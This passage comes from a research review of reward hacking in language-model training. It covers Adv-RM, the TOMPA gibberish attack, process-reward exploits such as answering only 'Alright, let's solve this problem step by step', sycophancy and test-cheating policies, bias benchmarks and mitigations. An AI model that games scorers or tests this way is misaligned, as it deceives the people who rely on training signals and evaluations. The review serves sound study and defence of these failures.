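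In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on several kinds of altered text at once. The most heavily retrained version did worse than the original on held-out preference pairs, but a policy trained against it drifted less from its starting point than one trained against the original. An AI judge also preferred the first policy's answers somewhat more often (45.8% to 38.9%, with the rest ties, at the stronger of two KL penalties).

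Tamber and colleagues also point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's retrained models against standard attacks. When a search stops working on a model, that shows only that the model resists that search. Their own experiments with a 3-billion-parameter reward model show how much the choice of search can matter. They took rejected responses that the model had correctly ranked below the preferred response and edited each one step by step, trying 256 variants at each of up to 512 steps, until it scored higher than the preferred response.

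| Reward model | Typos and shuffled words | Token swaps guided by the gradient | Swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Retrained on gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Retrained on several kinds of alteration | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The percentages are the share of edited responses that outscored the preferred one. Retraining on one kind of edit also helped against typos, but swaps proposed by a language model still worked nearly every time, although they needed more edits. Tamber and colleagues found that the same models would have looked much more robust than they are if the search budget had been smaller. Adv-RM's two rounds may have fixed most of the flaws that matter in training, since policies did train for longer, but the attack's failure after those rounds is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

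In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on exploits that look like ordinary answers. Their Llama 3.1 policy abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user 34.1% of the time before training, 67.6% after training against an ordinary reward model, and 47.6% with Adv-RM's retraining. The corresponding rates for code that cheats on its tests were 3.8%, 56.9% and 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to the limitation discussed above, that both reward models learned the same biases from the same data. They were comparing Adv-RM with a method of their own, which did better on every measure, so they had less reason to tune Adv-RM carefully.

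### Searching without a second reward model

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for high-scoring bad responses without reinforcement learning, so the search takes little compute. To get bad responses, it trains a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that the model tends to write the kind of response people reject. At each position, the search considers this model's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest combination of the reward model's score for the text so far and the token's probability. Including the probability keeps the text readable.

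However, it found high-scoring bad responses only about as well as simpler methods such as random edits. It was clearly better at finding good responses that the reward model scores too low. Both kinds of response stay close to fluent text, as do nearly all of Adv-RM's responses.

### A search that leaves natural language

Zhang and colleagues wanted to produce text that any reader would recognize as gibberish. A fluent policy rarely writes such text, so it would have few chances to learn which kinds score well. Their Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) avoids this problem by scrambling the policy's output before the reward model scores it.

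A language model's output is a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. TOMPA passes every number through a fixed mapping, turns the result back into text with the reward model's own vocabulary, and asks the reward model to score that text as an answer to the original prompt. The score then updates the policy that wrote the unscrambled version. The effect is that of a substitution cipher on whole tokens. The policy can go on writing fluent sentences, but the reward model receives fragments of code, foreign words and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues used two mappings:

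- With the identity mapping, the policy and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the numbers stay the same. The policy was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the reward model was built on Llama, so a number that means one word to Qwen means something unrelated to Llama. Numbers beyond the end of the Llama vocabulary become its last entry.
- With the random permutation, the policy and the reward model share a vocabulary, and a shuffle chosen once at the start replaces each ordinary token with another.

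Zhang and colleagues attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including a Llama-based one that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, with eight responses per prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. They then drew eight responses to each of 100 new prompts and counted an attack as successful if its response scored higher than a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

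| Responses | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: success | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The two reward models use different scales, so scores are comparable only within one model. On both, the trained gibberish scored far higher on average than GPT-5's answers. One permuted response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consisted of programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated and mixed with scraps of other languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

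Most of the failures on the Qwen-based model came from a few prompts. With the random permutation, 57 of 800 responses scored below the GPT-5 answer, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed. The gibberish scored about the same across the eight responses to a prompt, ranging on average from 14.04 to 15.49, and it probably failed where GPT-5's answer had scored unusually well.

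### How the search climbs

Scrambling alone produces almost none of the high scores. Before training, responses scrambled by the random permutation averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model, well below random tokens, and 1.1% of them scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. By the end of training, the average was +43.78.

Group Relative Policy Optimization can make progress from such a poor start because it only compares responses to the same prompt with each other. If all eight responses score between −20 and −16, the one at −16 still counts as better than average, and its tokens become more likely. The algorithm also divides each response's lead over the average by the group's standard deviation, so small differences among bad responses count as much as large ones. The policy can therefore start improving from gibberish that scores slightly better than the rest, without first sampling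 a high-scoring response by luck.

Like a policy in an ordinary training run, the search sees only the scores, not the reward model's weights or gradient.

They also cut the identity-mapping responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive scores. At 1,792 tokens the average was still only about +7, well under GPT-5's +17.48. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it to more than +30.

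Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the high score depends on the length of the sequence. It could equally depend on what the last 256 tokens contain. The reward model scored only finished responses during training, so training did not reward the policy for making any shorter piece score well. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or putting them at the front, would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report neither test. Under either explanation, an audit that cut responses off at 1,792 tokens would have found nothing that outscored GPT-5 on average, and a trend fitted to the shorter lengths would not have predicted the jump.

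### Rare pockets in low-scoring territory

Despite these scores, reward models mostly don't rate nonsense highly. None of the random strings beat its GPT-5 reference on the Llama-based model, and 1.0% did on the Qwen-based model. If there were 800 random strings, the same as the number of attack responses, the 95% upper bound on the Llama-based model's rate is about 0.4%. An auditor who tested for gibberish by generating random strings would have concluded that both models handle it well.

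This low-scoring territory contains small but fairly wide pockets of high scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score a solution step by step. It used the gradient to find 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions to competition problems, then measured how the score changed with distance from those tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, the volume under the score surface was 2.2 times as large around the optimized tokens as around random tokens, so nearby strings also scored fairly well. An isolated spike would be nearly impossible to find by trial and error, but in a wide pocket a search can raise the score through small changes.

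The number and size of these pockets are unknown. Each run of TOMPA ends in one or a few of them, and the text it finds varies with the mapping and the reward model. TOMPA succeeded with two mappings on each of two models, which suggests that a search starting in the right place can find such pockets without much difficulty.

### From a dedicated search to ordinary training

TOMPA's results don't carry over directly to a normal training run because Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty. At the usual strengths, the penalty for long strings of unrelated tokens would far outweigh the gain in reward, as calculated earlier. Repetition lowers the penalty, and their published examples are full of it, but nobody has measured how probable such text is under a reference policy.

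The mapping is also artificial. An ordinary policy would have to write the fragments itself, and it would start from good answers. A lot of low-scoring text probably separates those answers from the high-scoring gibberish, and reinforcement learning moves away from low-scoring text. The scrambled policy started at a low score, −18, so it did not have to lower its score first to reach the gibberish.

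One of the identity mapping's highest-scoring examples repeats a reserved marker from the Llama vocabulary over and over. That marker is the last entry in the vocabulary and replaces every out-of-range number, so the attack may partly exploit a symbol that a real system would strip from its input. The random permutation leaves special markers alone and scored even higher on the Llama-based model, so the result doesn't depend on exploiting that marker.

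Both targets are also 8-billion-parameter models from one developer's series, and each permutation used a single random seed. The experiment shows that a top-ranked reward model can have such pockets, but not that larger models or models with other training data have them, or that gibberish is a likely outcome of training.

A search with a KL penalty finds different exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy, the Hacker, to raise a fixed reward model's score while evading a classifier that learned to spot exploits, and they kept the penalty to prevent degenerate outputs. The Hacker learned to agree with users, pad its answers and cheat on programming tests. When its training covered only the programming tasks, its rate of sycophancy still rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Ordinary training probably leads to exploits more like these than like TOMPA's, though Beigi and colleagues chose the three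 tasks because researchers already knew how models cheat on them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also find a flaw that a more powerful search has missed. Tiwari and colleagues' 100 optimized tokens raised the small scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same tokens worked on problems from the following year. The gradient search failed against a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen team, where the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy against the Qwen model with reinforcement learning, the policy reached a perfect score and zero accuracy within 100 steps, answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

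The Qwen model's score for a solution is the lowest score of any of its steps. The gradient search could only add tokens in front of a flawed solution, so the flawed steps still kept the score low. The policy could avoid those low step scores by leaving the solution out.

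## What benchmarks and bias audits foresaw

Several of the reward models that these searches broke ranked high on public leaderboards. A benchmark for reward models is a shared audit set. Each developer runs a reward model on the same fixed responses, and a leaderboard ranks the results. Developers use the ranking to choose a reward model, so it matters how well a high rank predicts what happens during training.

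### Curated pairs and rewritten pairs

The best-known benchmark is *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model earns a point for scoring the better response higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Many pairs come from earlier chatbot tests, with labels the makers checked by hand. Others contrast a correct program with a buggy one, or test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a chatbot should refuse and an answer when it should not. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that RewardBench has 2,985 prompts and 5,970 responses.

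Leading models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first RewardBench. Most of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are real questions to chatbots that earlier benchmarks had not used. The responses come from 20 models and from people. Some wrong responses arose naturally, and others came from a model instructed to insert subtle factual errors. The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones, which plain accuracy does not measure.

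Nearly all the text in the two benchmarks is fluent and was written for the prompt by a person or a chatbot, so they can catch a *rare* exploit only by luck. A kind of response that turns up once in 10,000 such texts would more likely than not be missing from RewardBench's 5,970 responses. If it appeared once, a reward model that misjudged it would lose only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Neither benchmark was designed to include *extreme* text, such as an answer with every sentence in a list, or *alien* text, such as gibberish.

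*reWordBench* (2025) moves further from ordinary responses by rewriting RewardBench's items, for example by paraphrasing, in ways that should leave the better response better. Top-ranked reward models on RewardBench all proved brittle under these changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the rewrites as a test, describes large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. Some of the drop may come from real changes in meaning, because language models did the paraphrasing. The rewrites can include rare wordings that the original pairs lack, but not a response that is only an opener or a string of code fragments, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the content.

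### Twelve biases in one test

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests both AI judges and reward models for 12 types of bias, more than earlier tests covered. Seven concern the style of a response: length, references to authorities, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two concern a stated gender or race. The other three concern how a comparison is set up, such as the order of the two responses or a claim that most people prefer one of them, and they do not apply to a reward model that scores one response at a time.

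For each type, Zhou and colleagues took 500 pairs that people had already compared. For the seven style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For gender and race, a short statement of identity went in front of the better response. The main score, the bias sensitivity rate, is

(verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the edit)

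The table gives results for seven of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before the edit | Bias sensitivity rate | Most damaging feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | Formatting (22.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | Length (22.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | Length (66.0%) |
| Prometheus 7B, fine-tuned to judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | Concrete detail (68.6%) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | Stated race (21.1%) |
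| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 11.4% | Formatting (22.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | Stated race (39.3%) |

The last three are reward models. Two of them were almost equally accurate before the edits, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but afterwards the Skywork model was right on 81.5% of the pairs and the other on only 68.9%. Zhao and colleagues had found the same pattern in two AI judges that agreed equally well with people but differed widely on empty responses. The Skywork model's remaining errors look partly like noise. The edits turned 288 of its correct verdicts wrong and 243 of its wrong verdicts right, a difference just short of statistical significance.

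JudgeBiasBench probably understates any bias that strong judges share. After the style and identity pairs were rewritten, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them again, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the 3,004 of 4,500 pairs on which its verdict still matched the original human preference. Two people then checked 100 of the surviving rewrites and found that the better response was still better in 97, but they did not check the third of the pairs that the filter removed. In some of those, the rewriting had improved the worse response. In others, the added length or formatting may have caused Gemini to choose wrongly, and edits that cause errors in a strong judge are the ones most worth testing on weaker judges.

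The benchmark can detect an extreme exploit only if the exploit resembles a listed feature at the strength used in the rewriting. For example, the length test checks whether a scorer overrates long answers, so it would have missed the flaw in the faithfulness classifier described earlier, which led a model to write two-token summaries.

### Scores before training and results after it

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy on RewardBench predicts the outcome of optimization. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B into ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as flawed proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized a policy against each model, using best-of-n sampling and then PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome for each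 combination as the rise in gold score from optimizing against the proxy, divided by the rise from optimizing against the gold model.

The Pearson correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 57% of the variation under best-of-n and 41% under PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also measured how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate proxy. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if that proxy always gives the best of the nine policies. Under PPO it was 0.52, compared with about 0.31 for choosing at random.

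Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably improve the prediction. Compared with RewardBench's own responses, they raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. They may have helped so little because they still come from before training. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test set paired one of the best available responses with a middling one, presumably because a strongly optimized policy writes mostly high-quality responses, which the reward model has to tell apart.

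Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let d be the variance of the gold scores divided by the variance of the proxy's scores. When a response stands out by some amount on the proxy, d is the share of that lead that one can expect to be real quality. The accuracy on random pairs is then

1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

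A scorer with 75% accuracy would keep half of its apparent gains, and one with 90% accuracy would keep about nine tenths. Under this model, the share kept depends only on accuracy, but some measured best-of-n results did not fit the curve. At similar accuracies, optimization hardly lowered the gold score for any proxy when one reward model was the gold standard, but lowered it for nearly all of them when another was. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a fall means that the proxies' errors are not only independent noise.

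The design probably makes accuracy look more informative than it is in practice. The ten reward models differ only in the labels they were trained on. They all share a base model, including the one used as the gold standard, so any flaw that comes from Llama's pretraining counts as quality. A developer comparing reward models from different companies faces more sources of variation. The 90 combinations also come from only ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent cases.

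RewardBench 2 compares a larger and more varied set of reward models. In its best-of-16 test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses per question, all written by the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, for questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. But best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, and its KL divergence from the starting model is at most about 1.8 nats. Given the ratio bound described earlier, agreement under such light optimization is expected, and it is weak evidence about responses far from the starting model's usual ones.

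The PPO comparison used 17 reward models, the same starting model and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, reached 60.3. Policies trained against reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 also reached about 60, so beyond a modest threshold a better benchmark score did not give a better policy. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, often with no improvement over the starting model. These reward models were built on Llama Instruct rather than Tulu, the policy's own family. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

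For each run, the researchers reported the best checkpoint over a range of settings. That is a sensible way to compare recipes, but it leaves out what happened after the peak. Two reward models whose best checkpoints scored the same would look identical even if one policy then levelled off and the other began to write nonsense. The comparison is evidence of how high each curve rises, but it cannot show whether a benchmark score predicts a later collapse.

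*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training. Overfitting to the leaderboard could explain this. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for outside developers' models than for models trained in-house, and suggests that the outside developers may have tuned theirs to the older test. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that the pessimistic parts of an evaluation predict downstream results better than its average does, which would favour leaderboards that look for a reward model's worst failures.

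*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did, and attributed this to steadier training, as seen in the KL divergence. Independent high-accuracy models, each suited to its task, scored the language models, so the result depends on the scoring models not sharing the reward models' systematic errors.

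Accuracy might mislead in this way partly because it depends only on the order of two scores. If one reward model always scores the better response 0.1 points higher and another scores it a full point higher, both have perfect accuracy. But under the same KL penalty, the second moves the policy much further towards the better response. A more accurate reward model with larger gaps could therefore push a policy past its peak at a penalty that suits a less accurate one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also argues that accuracy alone may not show how useful a reward model is. *RewardBench 2* reports that this work found that the spread of scores over a policy's own responses matters too.

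In one case, an improvement on a static test of robustness, not just accuracy, carried over to training. The reWordBench paper trained reward models with a penalty that made their scores more consistent under rewriting. Policies trained with these reward models wrote better outputs according to AI judges, though the paper notes that human raters might have judged them differently.

### How far known biases go

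The best argument for audits is that policies mostly exploit reward model flaws people already know about. Lists, padding, heavy formatting and flattery were among the main faults in the training runs of Eisenstein, Beigi, Bukharin and their colleagues, and the GPT-4o update was sycophantic. JudgeBiasBench covers length, format and flattery, and a developer can test for all three in an afternoon with a few hundred edited pairs.

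Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give this argument its clearest support in *From Lists to Emojis*, because they measured reward models' biases before training policies against the same models. (This is not the group that searched for gibberish.) They studied seven features of responses: length, bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. Some of these features are already more common in preferred responses in the preference data. In 50,000 comparisons by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, 38.8% of preferred responses contained lists, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones. A dataset of GPT-4's preferences had a larger gap for bold text, which appeared in 42.8% of preferred responses and 16.8% of rejected ones. These gaps don't prove bias, since better answers may simply use more formatting.

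To isolate a feature's effect, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took 200 responses that had the feature, removed it, and counted how often a scorer preferred the original. GPT-4 Turbo did so between 76% and 90% of the time for each of the six features other than length. One open reward model preferred bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%. After other researchers retrained that model to reduce several other biases, its preference for bold text fell to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose to 84%.

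They then planted a bias. They started with preference pairs that had no bold text or lists and added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had the feature. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
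| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The initial collection held 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. Careless labelling or one annotator's taste could produce that many, and a random sample of 100 training pairs would have only about an even chance of including one of them. But an audit of the finished reward model finds the bias easily.

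Policies exploited these biases. The team used reward models to label five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 on the best and worst response to each prompt, using direct preference optimization. Every policy wrote more bold text and more lists than before training. The reward model with added bold pairs increased bold text more than the one without them, as expected from the audit. In further runs, the policy kept writing new responses for the reward model to score, either over three rounds of preference optimization or with PPO. This increased the bias more than a single round did for the same number of scored prompts. Most of these runs used a reward model with 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs. Two runs used reward models with less than 1% of planted pairs, one with bold text and one with lists.

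The audit was less useful for predicting how much a habit would grow. The reward model trained without any formatted responses preferred lists 51.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a neutral scorer, yet the policy trained on its labels still wrote more lists. An auditor with only that figure would have had no reason to expect the increase. With 200 pairs, however, the true preference could have been as high as about 58%, and training can amplify a slight preference. Responses with lists may also have been better in other ways, in which case the reward model may have rewarded their content.

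RewardBench barely detects these biases, because few of its pairs differ in formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, with a corrected one that preferred them 50.5% and 53% of the time. The ordinary model scored 98.3% on the easy chat items and 71.4% on the hard ones, and the corrected model scored 97.2% and 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained judges. One change in training cut a reward model's bias sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 12.2%, while its RewardBench accuracy went from 89.9% to 90.6%. Developers therefore have to test for known biases directly.

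### Exploits on nobody's list

People build lists of biases from what they have already noticed. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested seven, and Zhou and colleagues tested twelve. All three lists include length and formatting, but none includes answers that stop after the first sentence, often mention goblins, repeat the prompt or lack punctuation. They also omit the ellipses that came to dominate Pang and colleagues' translations.

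Auditing for more biases can help with some exploits that surprised their discoverers. For example, JudgeBiasBench tests for assertiveness, so it could at least have shown whether Lamparth and colleagues' reward model favoured the confident tone their policy adopted.

Some entries on the lists come close to an actual exploit without covering it. JudgeBiasBench tests whether a phrase such as "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses makes a judge favour the second. Like "Thought Process:", the phrase suggests reasoning but contains none. But in the benchmark a complete response always follows the phrase, so a judge could pass this test and still accept the phrase alone as an answer.

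Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for signs of bias in the internal activations of AI judges instead of in their scores. They recorded activations on answers with and without seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a claim that GPT-4 wrote the answer or that 92% of reviewers liked it, and used them to predict when a judge would mark an answer down unfairly. On three benchmarks kept out of training, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a text-only method and 0.5 for guessing. Findings about a cue can therefore carry over to new subjects. However, the three benchmarks contained the same seven kinds of cue, so the experiment does not show that the method would detect a new one.

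An auditor who relies on one static test can also choose the wrong reward model. *Think Twice* (2025) reports several reward models' scores on RewardBench and two other accuracy benchmarks, RM-Bench and RMB. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 on RewardBench, above Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's 92.0, but its RMB score of 60.2 was nearly ten points below the Nemotron model's. It was also the model that Adv-RM, the search by Bukharin and colleagues, fooled in every comparison that people judged. Its results on RM-Bench and RMB suggested a problem, although neither benchmark would have identified repeated prompts as the cause.

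The table below lists scorers that did well on a static test and later rewarded unwanted responses. "Attack" means researchers built a search or a set of strings to fool the scorer. "Training" means a training run simply rewarded a policy for scoring well.

The reward models from the top of public leaderboards all failed under attack. An ordinary policy, even when deliberately overtrained, fooled the three that Adv-RM attacked in only about a fifth of the comparisons. The failures in training involved an AI judge that had the correct answers in its prompt, a small classifier with a planted error, and a reward model whose policy only wrote more lists. The table is therefore better evidence that highly ranked reward models can have severe flaws than that ordinary training against them will expose those flaws.

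| Scorer | Static test and standing | Exploit | Attack or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench, 93.8% | Responses that repeat the prompt | Attack (Adv-RM) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | RewardBench, 92.0% | Responses without punctuation | Attack (Adv-RM) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | RewardBench, near the top | Gibberish in the middle of long text | Attack (Adv-RM) |
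| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, first with 84.1%; JudgeBiasBench, tied for the lowest sensitivity of seven reward models | Gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers | Attack (TOMPA) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2, sixth with 78.4%; JudgeBiasBench, tied for the lowest sensitivity | Gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers | Attack (TOMPA) |
| LLaMA3-70B as a judge | VerifyBench, 92.5% | Near-empty responses such as "Solution" | Attack (fixed strings) |
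| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | VerifyBench, 94.3% | "Thought Process:" with no answer | Training |
| Pang and colleagues' Sudoku classifier | Held-out grids, 99.3% | Invalid grids ending in 7 | Training, after a planted labelling error |
| Reward model trained without bold text or lists, from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues | Format audit, 51.0% preference for lists, where 50% is neutral | More lists | Training |

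## Attempts to detect or cover unseen responses

A list of biases can't include an exploit that nobody has noticed, so several groups have looked for remedies that don't depend on a list. Some lower the score of any response that looks unfamiliar, or discard responses on which several scorers disagree. Others change the preference data so that fewer responses fall outside its support. Training a policy under each remedy also tests how far it can reduce unnoticed exploits, since the policy either stops finding bad responses that score well or finds new ones.

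### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes get a "curiosity" bonus for exploring. A small network learns to predict some property of each situation, and the agent earns extra reward where the prediction is poor, because a poor prediction suggests the situation is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns this bonus into a penalty called caution.

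Their network has to predict the reward model's own internal activations. For a prompt x and response y, let T(x, y) be the list of numbers that one layer of the reward model produces. A small second network P learns to reproduce that list on ordinary responses from the reference policy, which requires no human labels. The adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences and λ sets the strength of the penalty. P has seen only ordinary responses, so its error should be small on those and larger on strange ones.

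The test used best-of-n sampling. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on public preference data picked one. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to grade-school math questions from GSM8K, then used the same predictor on harder math (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning questions (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

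| Questions | Reward model alone | Caution penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy rises and then falls as usual when more answers are sampled, and on BigBench-Hard the highest-scoring of 512 answers is almost never right. Adding the penalty for atypical answers removes most of the fall on GSM8K. The paper describes accuracy there as rising throughout, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer is more accurate than using the reward model, with or without the penalty.

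The penalty may improve accuracy partly by avoiding badly formatted answers, if the grader looks for the required format. The prompt told the model to put its final number after a particular marker. Out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored this instruction first, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first.

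Predictors that are too accurate also work less well. Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones on ordinary responses, but the answers selected with them at n = 512 were 78.4% to 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues think an accurate predictor also learns to predict the activations for strange responses, and so stops flagging them. Using a randomly initialized network's activations instead of the reward model's lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 74.9% at the best setting.

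Caution penalizes unusual responses and needs no second scorer, so it could catch a bad response even if all reward models shared the same error. It should catch gibberish, but not a flaw that ordinary responses already contain. If half of the reference policy's answers are lists, for example, the predictor learns to expect lists, and the penalty does not correct a reward model that overrates them. The test also covered only rare responses, not ones the reference policy would almost never produce, because best-of-512 can make a response at most 512 times as likely.

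*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related measure, the Cluster Separation Index, which flags responses whose features inside the reward model lie far from the cluster of ordinary responses. Responses from overoptimized policies tend to fall outside that cluster, so unfamiliarity is some evidence of exploits in trained policies too.

### Disagreement between scorers

An older approach looks for responses that several reward models score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models and tried optimizing the lowest of their scores as well as the average. With the lowest score, a mistakenly high rating from one model doesn't help a response that another model rates poorly. Averaging brought only limited improvement, and Bukharin and colleagues describe this line of work as slowing reward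 hacking without preventing it. Taking the lowest score cannot help with errors that every model in the ensemble shares, as happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026; not the Liu and colleagues who wrote the statistical survey) apply the idea in *Judging the Judges* to AI judges that grade responses against a list of criteria. Two judges rate each response from 1 to 5. If their ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale (30% in the medical experiments), the response gets the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts that average before each update, so a disputed response has no effect on the policy.

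The method also weights each judge's rating by the judge's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the five possible ratings. A judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has an expected rating of 3 and a variance of 1, which gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the other judge is certain of a 4, its weight is 1, and the combined rating is 3.67.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions and graded it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

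| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o mini, the best single judge | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

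Combining two judges beat the best single judge only when the researchers also dropped the disputed responses. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the benchmark's grader, but the best combination also ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. When the team tested different thresholds with DeepSeek and Gemini on 1,000 HealthBench questions, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. Leaving out a few disputed responses seems unlikely to do so much harm, so training runs probably differ a lot by chance. The HealthBench confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for this variation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the team did repeat the training with five seeds, and the gain over the best single judge (0.412 compared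 with 0.406) was not statistically significant.

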